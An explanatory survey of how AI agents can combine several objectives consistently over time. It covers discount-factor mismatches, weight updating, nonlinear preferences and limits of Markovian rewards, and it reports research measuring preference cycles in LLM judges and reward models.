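The repair seems able to fail even when some policy can reach the goal from every state, though Rustagi and colleagues state that it always succeeds in that case. Suppose an underwater robot in region A, where speed comes first, can reach the goal directly or more quickly through region B. In B, protecting coral comes first, and the quick route damages coral. The policy for A sends the robot into B, and the policy for B sends it back, because moving back and forth damages nothing. If A ranks higher, the repair leaves both choices as they are. Going directly from A to the goal is never an option in the repair, because the policy for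 A is computed as if speed came first in B too.

The repair still worked every time in simulations of an underwater robot, a warehouse robot and a taxi. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, as a percentage averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each setting.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged policies without repair | 88.4 | 83 | 95.2 |
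| Neural network given the state and weights | 62.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Merged policies with repair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repair, with contexts inferred from examples | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

In the last row, the algorithm had to infer from ten expert demonstrations which context applied where. It found no loops, but its check requires only some chance of reaching the goal, and mistakes about the contexts often made that chance small in the taxi setting. Rustagi and colleagues also ran a real wheeled robot in an indoor model of the warehouse. The robot reached the goal only with the repair.

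All these tests used a fixed map of contexts. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) lists contexts that change over time as a problem for future work.

### Work, play and two discount factors

Plans can also reverse with fixed weights if the objectives discount the future at different rates. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. A constant factor keeps a single objective consistent over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that every other way of discounting can produce preferences that change as time passes.

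Adding two objectives with different constant discount factors produces one of those other ways of discounting. Suppose two equally weighted objectives value a reward equally, one with a factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. Their sum falls by 30 per cent over the first step of delay, 24 per cent over the second and 19 per cent over the third. The combination therefore discounts near delays more steeply than distant ones, as does someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow but would wait the extra day for two apples if the choice were 50 days away.

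Pitis shows how much harm this can do. At each step an agent can work or play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives have a weight of 1.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

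The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it again decides to play for one more day. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no way of combining such objectives avoids the problem unless it takes the past into account. The theorem uses four axioms:

- The overall preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, as each objective's preferences do.
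- They are dynamically consistent.
- They satisfy Pareto indifference.
- The rule must work for any combination of objectives, and every objective must be able to affect the result.

No overall preferences satisfy all four if the objectives may have different discount factors and the agent has at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between them tomorrow on each of two objectives. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Each objective discounts its own difference, so the overall difference today is

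w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. But dynamic consistency and the expected utility axioms imply that the overall preferences have a discount factor of their own, γ. The difference today is therefore also

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Pitis mixes plans at random so that the mixture and another plan have equal value under the first objective but not under the second. Then D₁ is zero, and the two expressions can be equal only if γ = γ₂. A different mixture makes D₂ zero, which requires γ = γ₁. In the work and play example, γ would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5. If γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, fixed weights are consistent.

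### Multiplying each weight by its own discount factor

The way out is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor:

new wᵢ = γᵢ × old wᵢ

After one period of play, work has a weight of 0.9 and play has a weight of 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. At the start, the two plans were worth 3.20 and 3.18. Each is now worth 0.5 less because the agent has already earned that much by playing. With the updated weights, every later comparison agrees with the original one.

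In this case, holding the weights constant causes the reversal, so they must change for preferences to stay consistent. The agent needs to remember only one number for each objective, not everything it has done. The theorem determines the ratios between the new weights but not their overall size, which Pitis leaves open as a question about values.

Economists had already debated this problem. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv showed that if people discount the future differently, every Pareto efficient way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time, unless one person dictates the result. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that this result depends on an unstated assumption they call time invariance, which requires the group to rank future plans the same way whatever the date.

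Dropping that assumption makes consistency possible. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of people's utilities is consistent over time if and only if each person's weight shrinks in proportion to her own discount factor. Pitis later derived the same rule for reinforcement learning. Millner and Heal also show that the rule is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and applying them to lifetime totals counted from the starting date. On this reading, the group's values never change, and the weights appear to change only because each new calculation starts from the present.

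*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a hotel example to show that the problem arises even if everyone receives the same rewards. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They could spend a year and $1 million each on an upgrade, after which each would earn $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

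| Years before upgrading | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best compromise is to wait exactly two years. An agent that recalculated with equal weights every year would always decide to wait two more years, so it would never upgrade. With the shrinking weights, Alice's weight after two years is 4/9 and Bob's is 1/9. Upgrading is then worth 5.11 and waiting another year is worth 5.00, so the agent upgrades on time.

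Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best policy needs no memory beyond the number of steps taken. A computer can find it in a reasonable time if the discount factors are not too close together. Surprisingly, finding the best policy that ignores the number of steps is harder. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

### Should the first period decide everything?

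The shrinking weights give a lot of power to whoever makes the first plan. After ten periods, play has only about 0.3 per cent of the weight of work, however much the agent would enjoy it. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle policy over long periods, because preferences change and people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

Millner and Heal defend consistency within a group whose members stay the same. They imagine twins who inherit a fortune. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each twin half, and ten years later Ada has spent far more of her share than Bertha has. If the planner still gave the twins equal weights and looked only at the future, she would want to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. This seems unfair, since both had equal shares and used them as they wished. Millner and Heal accept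 that constant weights may describe decisions between generations better, because each generation makes its own decision.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, the new weight is a blend of the inherited weight and the weight the objective would have if the agent were starting afresh:

new wᵢ = η × (γᵢ/γ) × old wᵢ + (1 − η) × fresh wᵢ

Here γ is the overall discount factor, and η ranges from 0, where the agent starts again each period and procrastinates, to 1, where the first period determines everything.

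To test the rule, Pitis supposes that the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps. It starts out enjoying play as before, but by the end it values play only as an occasional treat, once every ten steps. The last column shows how good the resulting behaviour is, judged from the first step.

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
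| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the first period keeps 97 per cent of the value it could have had, and the agent still comes to follow its new tastes. This is possible because the first period puts little weight on the distant future. The agent departs from its first plan, which is a small inconsistency. Its size depends on the discount factors, so a first period that put much more weight on the distant future would lose more value.

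### When people disagree about the facts

Discount factors shift the weights on a schedule that the agent can work out in advance. If the objectives belong to people with different beliefs, efficiency can also require the weights to shift in response to events.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who jointly commission a machine. They have different goals and make different predictions about what the machine will observe. Each knows what the other believes but keeps her own beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both, each judging by her own beliefs.

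Critch proves that under any such policy, a person's weight at each moment is her starting weight multiplied by the probability she assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. Suppose two people start with weights of 0.5 each, and the machine observes an event that one gave a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the same thing happens again, with the same probabilities, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

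The weights change in the same way that Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of two hypotheses, and the proof uses this resemblance. In the proof, an imaginary coin flip picks one of the two people, whose beliefs are then true and whose goals are the right ones. The starting weights are each person's chances of being picked. The policies that are best in this imaginary world are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. Each observation is evidence about who was picked, so it changes how much each person's goals should count.

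In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will show a green one. One policy gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot with fixed weights can't match this for both people. It always gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below a third, always gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and always splits it if her weight is in between.

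The policy is effectively a bet, and its appeal depends on the two people disagreeing about the probabilities. Whatever the camera shows, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so their combined utility is 30, compared with 40 from sharing. The comparison is the same under any single set of beliefs, right or wrong. Pitis similarly objects that the result is bad for the group if the machine has better information than the people it serves, and suggests trying to agree on the probabilities first.

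Critch also notes that Pareto optimality is a weak standard. A machine that served one person and ignored the other would meet it, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. They may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should learn from him instead of betting against him.

### When past rewards affect the best next step

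Some designers want an agent to balance its objectives over a whole task, so they apply a nonlinear function to the final totals. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. At each step, it can give a ride where it is or travel to the other neighbourhood, B. The best totals it can reach, counting rides in A and then rides in B, are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

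No fixed weights make the balanced option, (1, 1), the best, because the weight on A would have to be below a third to beat (3, 0) and above a half to beat (0, 2). But if the designer multiplies the two totals instead, the balanced option scores 1 and the others score 0.

The taxi can follow this plan only if it keeps track of the rides it has given. It starts in A and is still there after one ride, when it should leave, but a policy that depends only on the taxi's location would always do the same thing in A. Multiplying only the rewards still to come would not help. With two steps left, the taxi could give two more rides in A or one in B, and both products are zero, so it would have no reason to go to B.

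Past rewards can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent maximizes the product of its two total rewards and can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) from now on. If it has earned nothing so far, the products are 1 and 0, so it should take (1, 1). If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should take (10, 0).

Planning becomes consistent again if the agent treats its collected rewards as part of the state. Without discounting, the value of being in state s with collected rewards c and t steps left is

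V(s, c, t) = the highest expected value, over all actions a, of V(s′, c + r(s, a), t − 1)

where s′ is the next state. When no steps remain, the value is the designer's function of c. The marginal weights change as the rewards build up, but they come from a single utility function, so the agent does not reverse its plans.

Planning with the extra information takes a lot of computation. If there are five objectives and each of 100 steps can add at most one point to each objective, there are about ten billion combinations of totals, even when the agent rounds them to whole numbers. Peng and colleagues use such rounding to find approximately optimal policies. In a simulated taxi service with two groups of passengers, their method averaged 7.56 on the geometric mean of the totals, against 6.41 for the best alternative. With five groups it averaged 2.31, against 1.18. A method with fixed equal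 weights scored zero both times. When the score was instead the total for the worst-served group, a simpler method that switched between groups at fixed intervals did better with two groups, scoring 4.07 against 3.00.

It also matters whether the agent averages before or after applying the utility function. Peng and colleagues average the utility of the totals, so every run has to be balanced. Another approach applies the utility function to the average totals, which suits a policy that will run many times but can make an agent reverse its plan within a single run. For example, suppose the utility function multiplies the two average totals. A fair coin flip between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is then worth 1, so the agent prefers it to a sure (0.9, 0.9), which is worth 0.81. Once the coin has landed, either result is worth 0, and the agent would switch to (0.9, 0.9) if it still could.

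In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that neither approach is enough, because nonlinear effects can occur on several timescales within one problem. For example, a taxi company might want a fair spread of rides both each day and over the whole year.

An ordinary agent can stop receiving rewards once it has learned its policy. But an agent whose policy depends on the rewards it has collected generally has to keep measuring them while it is in use, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out. The exception is when the agent always has the same total on reaching a given state. A taxi can count its own rides, but an agent that learned from human ratings would need a person or program to keep rating it.

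### When several objectives reduce to one reward

A designer cannot always find one reward function that makes an ordinary agent behave as she wants. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate consider Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and assume that all objectives share one discount factor. The designer ranks policies by their expected totals on each objective. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce her ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum with fixed weights.

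Several popular rules fail this test, apart from special cases:

- Ranking policies by one objective and using the next only to break ties fails if at least two of the objectives genuinely differ, meaning that they neither always agree, nor always disagree, nor treat all policies alike.
- Ranking policies by their worst total fails unless the same objective is always the lowest.
- Counting how many objectives reach a set threshold fails if any threshold separates some policies from others.
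- Maximizing one objective while keeping another above a minimum fails unless the two objectives agree, no policy exceeds the minimum, or every policy meets it.

The result concerns the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate consider making one policy optimal too weak a standard, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. The reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

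The first design, in which the weights depend on the state, produces Markovian rewards, but this theorem does not cover them. These rewards can rank one policy above another even when both have the same total on every objective, as with the two chatbots that were equally safe and equally helpful on average. The designer's ranking therefore depends on more than the totals.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit on expressing risk aversion. A designer might prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total reward. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank every sequence of states and actions the same way, the total from one must be a straight-line function of the total from the other. No Markovian reward can therefore reproduce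 the curved function of the total in every environment. As in the taxi example, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected.

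## Do reward models and language models show preference cycles?

A reward model that gives each reply to a prompt one fixed score cannot produce a cycle among those replies. Cycles can occur when a language model reads two replies together and picks the better one. The human choices used to train both kinds of model can also form cycles, especially when developers pool many people's choices.

Developers often use language models as judges because human ratings are slow and expensive. Whether a judge's preferences can cycle depends on how the developer asks for its verdict and uses the answer.

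### Judges that score each reply separately

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four language models to score replies from 1 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. Wang and colleagues found that the average score, weighted by these probabilities, agreed with human preferences more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 tests. Some of these tests used judges that read two replies at once. When the judge scores each reply separately, both methods give each reply a single number, so neither can produce a cycle.

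Two other methods that they tried can. One imagines drawing a mark at random for each of two replies, and favours the reply that would win more often. Suppose a judge's marks for three replies have these probabilities:

| Reply | Equally likely marks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A mark for reply a can be paired with a mark for reply b in nine ways, and reply a wins in five of them. Reply b also beats reply c in five of nine pairings, as does reply c against reply a. The three replies have the same average mark, but comparing randomly drawn marks produces a cycle. A developer would find the same cycle by having the judge draw marks at random many times and counting the wins.

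The other method sorts each reply's possible marks from lowest to highest and favours the reply that has the higher mark at more positions. This is also a majority vote, and it produces the same cycle. Neither method improved accuracy much. With GPT-4o as the judge, they agreed with the human label on 87.8 and 87.9 per cent of RewardBench comparisons, compared with 88.0 per cent for the average mark.

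GPT-4o judged replies more accurately when it saw both at once, reaching 90.5 per cent, so a developer who scores replies separately to rule out cycles may lose some accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was more accurate when it scored replies separately, at 79.3 per cent against 74.2 per cent when it saw both.

A judge can also rank a whole list of replies at once, so its preferences within that list cannot form a cycle. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human judgements, GPT-4o scored 86.8 per cent by ranking lists and 87.3 per cent by comparing pairs. But adding a reply to the list could change the order of the others, and Wang and colleagues found that list ranking was the method most sensitive to the order in which replies were presented.

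### How often pairwise judges cycle

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured cycles on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions with replies from many models. They chose four sets of three models and had a judge compare the three replies to each instruction in pairs. Judges often favour a reply because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair twice in each order and averaged the answers. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive.

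| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between best, middle and worst | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| Worst clearly behind, other two close | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| All three close | 8.5 | 20.9 |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better, and on over 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences depended on the order of the replies.

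The order of the replies also affected GPT-4-Turbo, but some of its cycles remained on instructions where swapping the replies changed none of its preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute these remaining cycles to the judge's "latent comparison criteria". That could mean the weights vary with the pair of replies, but they do not test this. Giving the judge a checklist, one way to make it consider every objective, reduced intransitivity only slightly. Asking it to reason step by step made order matter less but produced more intransitive preferences.

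Xu and colleagues found no cycles among any three of the 20 models they compared once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over instructions, but the strengths of preference were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged its own replies, rated itself level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. These strengths fail the zero-sum loop test without forming a cycle. Such inconsistencies matter when ranking models by their win rate against a single opponent, because only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 was the opponent.

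Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three later judges on questions that need long answers. They report that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 per cent. These figures look similar to Xu and colleagues' but seem to be percentages of a different total. Jahan and colleagues compare answer A with B and B with C, and treat the three answers as testable only if B wins one comparison and loses the other. If B wins both or loses both, comparing A with C cannot complete a cycle.

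A judge that tossed a coin would score 50 per cent on that base instead of 25. If the labels A, B and C were random, the three rates would correspond to cycles in about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all sets of three answers. Gemini-2.5-flash would then be about as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo was in the earlier study, and much more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Jahan and colleagues also trained a simple model whose preferences cannot cycle, because it scores each answer on nine criteria, such as completeness and factuality, and adds the scores with fixed weights. It agreed with human choices 68.3 per cent of the time, against 69.4 per cent for GPT-4o and about 68 per cent for the other two judges. On this test, the freedom to weigh each pair differently added at most about one percentage point of agreement. The simple model's weight on relevance was negative, so an answer that became more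 relevant but was otherwise unchanged would lose points, which violates dominance.

All five judges are older than the leading models of late 2026. Newer judges may cycle less, just as GPT-4-Turbo cycled less than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### One model, several rankings

A judge can give different answers when someone repeats a question, so an observed cycle may come from random error, from a model that switches between several consistent rankings, or from preferences that really are cyclic. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue for the switching explanation. They tested seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of items in four sets of 50:

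- jokes, where the model chose the funnier one;
- people in the path of a runaway car, where it chose which of two to sacrifice;
- American cities, where it chose the more populous one;
- radioactive isotopes, where it chose the one with the longer half-life.

The researchers used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders, and labeled the items with random letters. They repeated every comparison several times for each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

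Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking plus random error could explain the answers. If the errors are independent and equally large for every item, choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks i over j 60 per cent of the time and j over k 80 per cent of the time should pick i over k at least 80 per cent of the time. They measured how far the choices fell short of this standard, averaged over all sets of three items.

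To estimate how much shortfall would arise by chance, they calculated each item's average share of wins and fitted a curve that predicts the winner of a pair from the difference between the two shares. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger difference never lowered the chance of winning. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

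Neither the wording nor the order explains this result. The researchers repeated the test within each of the eight conditions, and the excess was statistically significant in every condition for all 27 combinations of model and task that they list. The excess was sometimes small. For example, it was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

However, the test does not establish that the models have cycles, or even that they have more than one ranking. A model that picked i over k 70 per cent of the time in the example above would fail the test but still rank i above j and j above k. Such choices fit He and Natenzon's model, in which each option has one fixed total but some pairs are harder to compare than others. The test therefore rules out a single ranking only if the same kind of error applies to every pair.

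### Estimating the number of rankings

The next step was to fit a model with up to five rankings. Each time the language model answers, it is as if it first picked ranking k with probability πₖ and then used it to compare the two items:

P(i beats j) = π₁P₁(i, j) + … + π₅P₅(i, j)

Pₖ(i, j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(sₖ(i) − sₖ(j)))

Here sₖ(i) is item i's score in ranking k, and αₖ is the chance of answering by a coin toss. The rest of the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because language models' responses sometimes describe the choice as random, particularly in moral dilemmas.

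They summarize the result as an effective number of rankings, in which rankings the model seldom uses count for less. Three equally common rankings count as 3. The human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into three rankings, but their shares are 59, 26 and 15 per cent, so they count as 2.57. The table gives this number for each task and the excess shortfall on moral dilemmas from the first test, in percentage points (median over the eight conditions).

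| Model | Excess shortfall, moral dilemmas | Rankings, moral dilemmas | Rankings, half-lives | Rankings, jokes | Rankings, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
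| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The highest estimates are hard to interpret. The model allows at most five rankings, so 4.89 is close to the ceiling, and the method was less accurate with five rankings than with fewer in trials on simulated data. Four of the other estimates come from calculations that did not converge properly: jokes for DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo, moral dilemmas for Qwen 2.5, and half-lives for Qwen 3.6.

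The lowest estimates are a bigger problem for the theory. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas is one ranking, but the model failed the test for a single ranking there. A single ranking with random coin tosses satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the fitted model doesn't explain Gemma 4's violations. The same conflict arises in seven other cases where the estimate is 1.00. In one of them, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess shortfall was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible causes, errors correlated between items and comparisons along several dimensions (as in Tversky's work), but test neither.

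The best evidence for several rankings comes from a prediction test. The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs, fitted the rest with either one ranking or several, and predicted the held-out answers. Using several rankings usually predicted them at least as well as using one, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. There was little or no gain on jokes and cities, although most of the models tested supposedly had several rankings there too.

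Multiple rankings do not necessarily reflect different values. On moral dilemmas, the most common human ranking spares children and pregnant women, while the next most common spares doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the most common human one. City populations, however, are a matter of fact, and DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The correct position is about 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Averaging rankings would be a reasonable compromise between different values, but averaging these would only combine the model's mistakes.

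### Hidden context in human choices

Pooling can also distort the human choices that train a reward model, even if each person is consistent. The AI researchers Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who made it or what they needed the reply for. Their main result, as summarized in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), is that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks replies as the Borda count does.

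This follows because training adjusts the scores until the model predicts the right total number of wins for each reply. So if the data cover every pair equally often, the reply with the highest average share of wins gets the highest score. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three replies in the order a, b, c and the other 45 per cent rank them b, c, a.

| Reply | Share of wins against the other two | Average |
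|---|---|---|
| a | 55% against b, 55% against c | 55% |
| b | 45% against a, 100% against c | 72.5% |
| c | 45% against a, 0% against b | 22.5% |

A majority prefers a to each of the others, and there is no cycle, but the reward model puts b first. If the developer had collected no comparisons involving c, the model would have put a first. The trained model gives each reply a fixed score and satisfies menu independence, but those scores depend on which replies were in the training data.

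The reward model's ranking can also differ from a ranking by average value. For example, a recipe might suit most people slightly better than the alternative but be dangerous for people with an allergy. If its value is one point higher than the alternative's for 80 per cent of users and ten points lower for the rest, it is worse by 1.2 points on average (0.8 − 2 = −1.2). But in a Bradley–Terry model the majority choose the recipe 73 per cent of the time and the others almost never do, so it wins about 58 per cent of the pooled comparisons. The reward model therefore favours it. Recording who has an allergy would solve the problem, because the model could then score the recipe separately for each group.

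### How likely is a majority cycle?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how often pooled preferences contain a cycle, which no reward model can reproduce. In a simulation with three replies, only about 6 per cent of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

More replies create more opportunities. The theorem assumes at least three labellers, each of whom ranks all n replies without ties and independently of the others. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle is no lower than

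1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of replies grows.

When labellers rank replies at random, a majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of replies grows. With three labellers and three replies, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 1 in 18. Thirty replies can be divided into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that at least one group does is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. With 300 replies it is more than 99 per cent. The true chances are higher because cycles can also form among replies from different groups.

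Liu and colleagues extend the result to replies of unequal quality. Each reply has a weight, and each labeller builds her ranking from the top, choosing the next reply with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so no reply can be arbitrarily worse than another. The result relies heavily on this condition, which ensures that a large set contains many replies close enough in quality to form cycles.

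People's disagreements are rarely so random. For example, if replies differ only in length and people's preferences over length are single-peaked, Black's result rules out a majority cycle when the number of people is odd. The theorem also concerns only whether at least one cycle exists among the replies, not how common cycles are or whether they involve the best replies. A dataset with only two replies to each prompt cannot contain a cycle within a prompt, whatever the labellers prefer.

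### Do richer representations expose more cycles?

A reward model converts each reply into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list. Two replies with the same representation must therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues argue that a more detailed representation has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it separates more replies and may reveal cycles among them.

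A reward model's excess loss measures how much worse it predicts pooled choices than a model that knows the true percentages. It is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from replies that the representation fails to distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences among distinguishable replies that no single score can reproduce.

In their example, three replies have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). People prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. A representation that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first and third replies, so the model has to predict an even split between them. Using both features separates all three replies, but no set of scores can match the percentages. Each reply would need a score 0.69 higher than the next one's, so the differences around the loop would sum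 to 2.08, when they must sum to zero.

The richer representation does no worse than the simpler one in this example. With either, the best the model can do is give all three replies the same score, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison. The extra feature only moves the loss from one part to the other. In general, if a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one, a model can give the same scores as before without using the new ones, so with a perfect fit, extra detail cannot increase the total loss.

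Dong and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data and three real datasets, Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If each representation kept the distinctions of the previous one, this minimum must have come from imperfect fitting or limits on the scores, not from the cycles.

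In Jester and Sushi, each person's preferences come from ratings or a ranking, so they are consistent apart from possible ties, and any cycles in the data come from pooling. A high agreement cost does not prove there is a cycle. Suppose two people both rank reply a above b and b above c, but one sees a gap of one point between neighbours and the other a gap of three. Their pooled choices imply that a leads b by 1.67 and b leads c by 1.67, but that a leads c by only 2.74, less than the sum of 3.34. No single set of scores fits all three gaps, even though both people agree about the order.

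### Telling noise, mixtures and shifting weights apart

Tests that psychologists developed for people can help identify why a judge's preferences cycle. The three replies from earlier sections score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on safety, helpfulness and format. The table shows the percentage of the time that three imaginary judges would make each choice between these replies.

| Judge | b over a | a over c | c over b | Sum |
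|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ranks by helpfulness, with 10% errors | 90 | 90 | 10 | 190 |
| Picks one objective at random each time and ranks by it | 67 | 67 | 67 | 200 |
| Gives large gaps less weight per point, with 10% errors | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |

The judge with one ranking satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, which limits the sum to 200. The judge that switches objectives satisfies only the triangle inequality, and the judge whose weights depend on the pair satisfies neither.

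Language models suit tests for preference cycles better than people do. Birnbaum objected that a person's repeated choices are not independent, because the person's preferences drift. With a language model, a developer can start each comparison afresh with the same model and settings, so earlier answers don't affect later ones. The developer also has to keep the wording and order fixed, or an effect of the layout may look like a change in the model's ranking.

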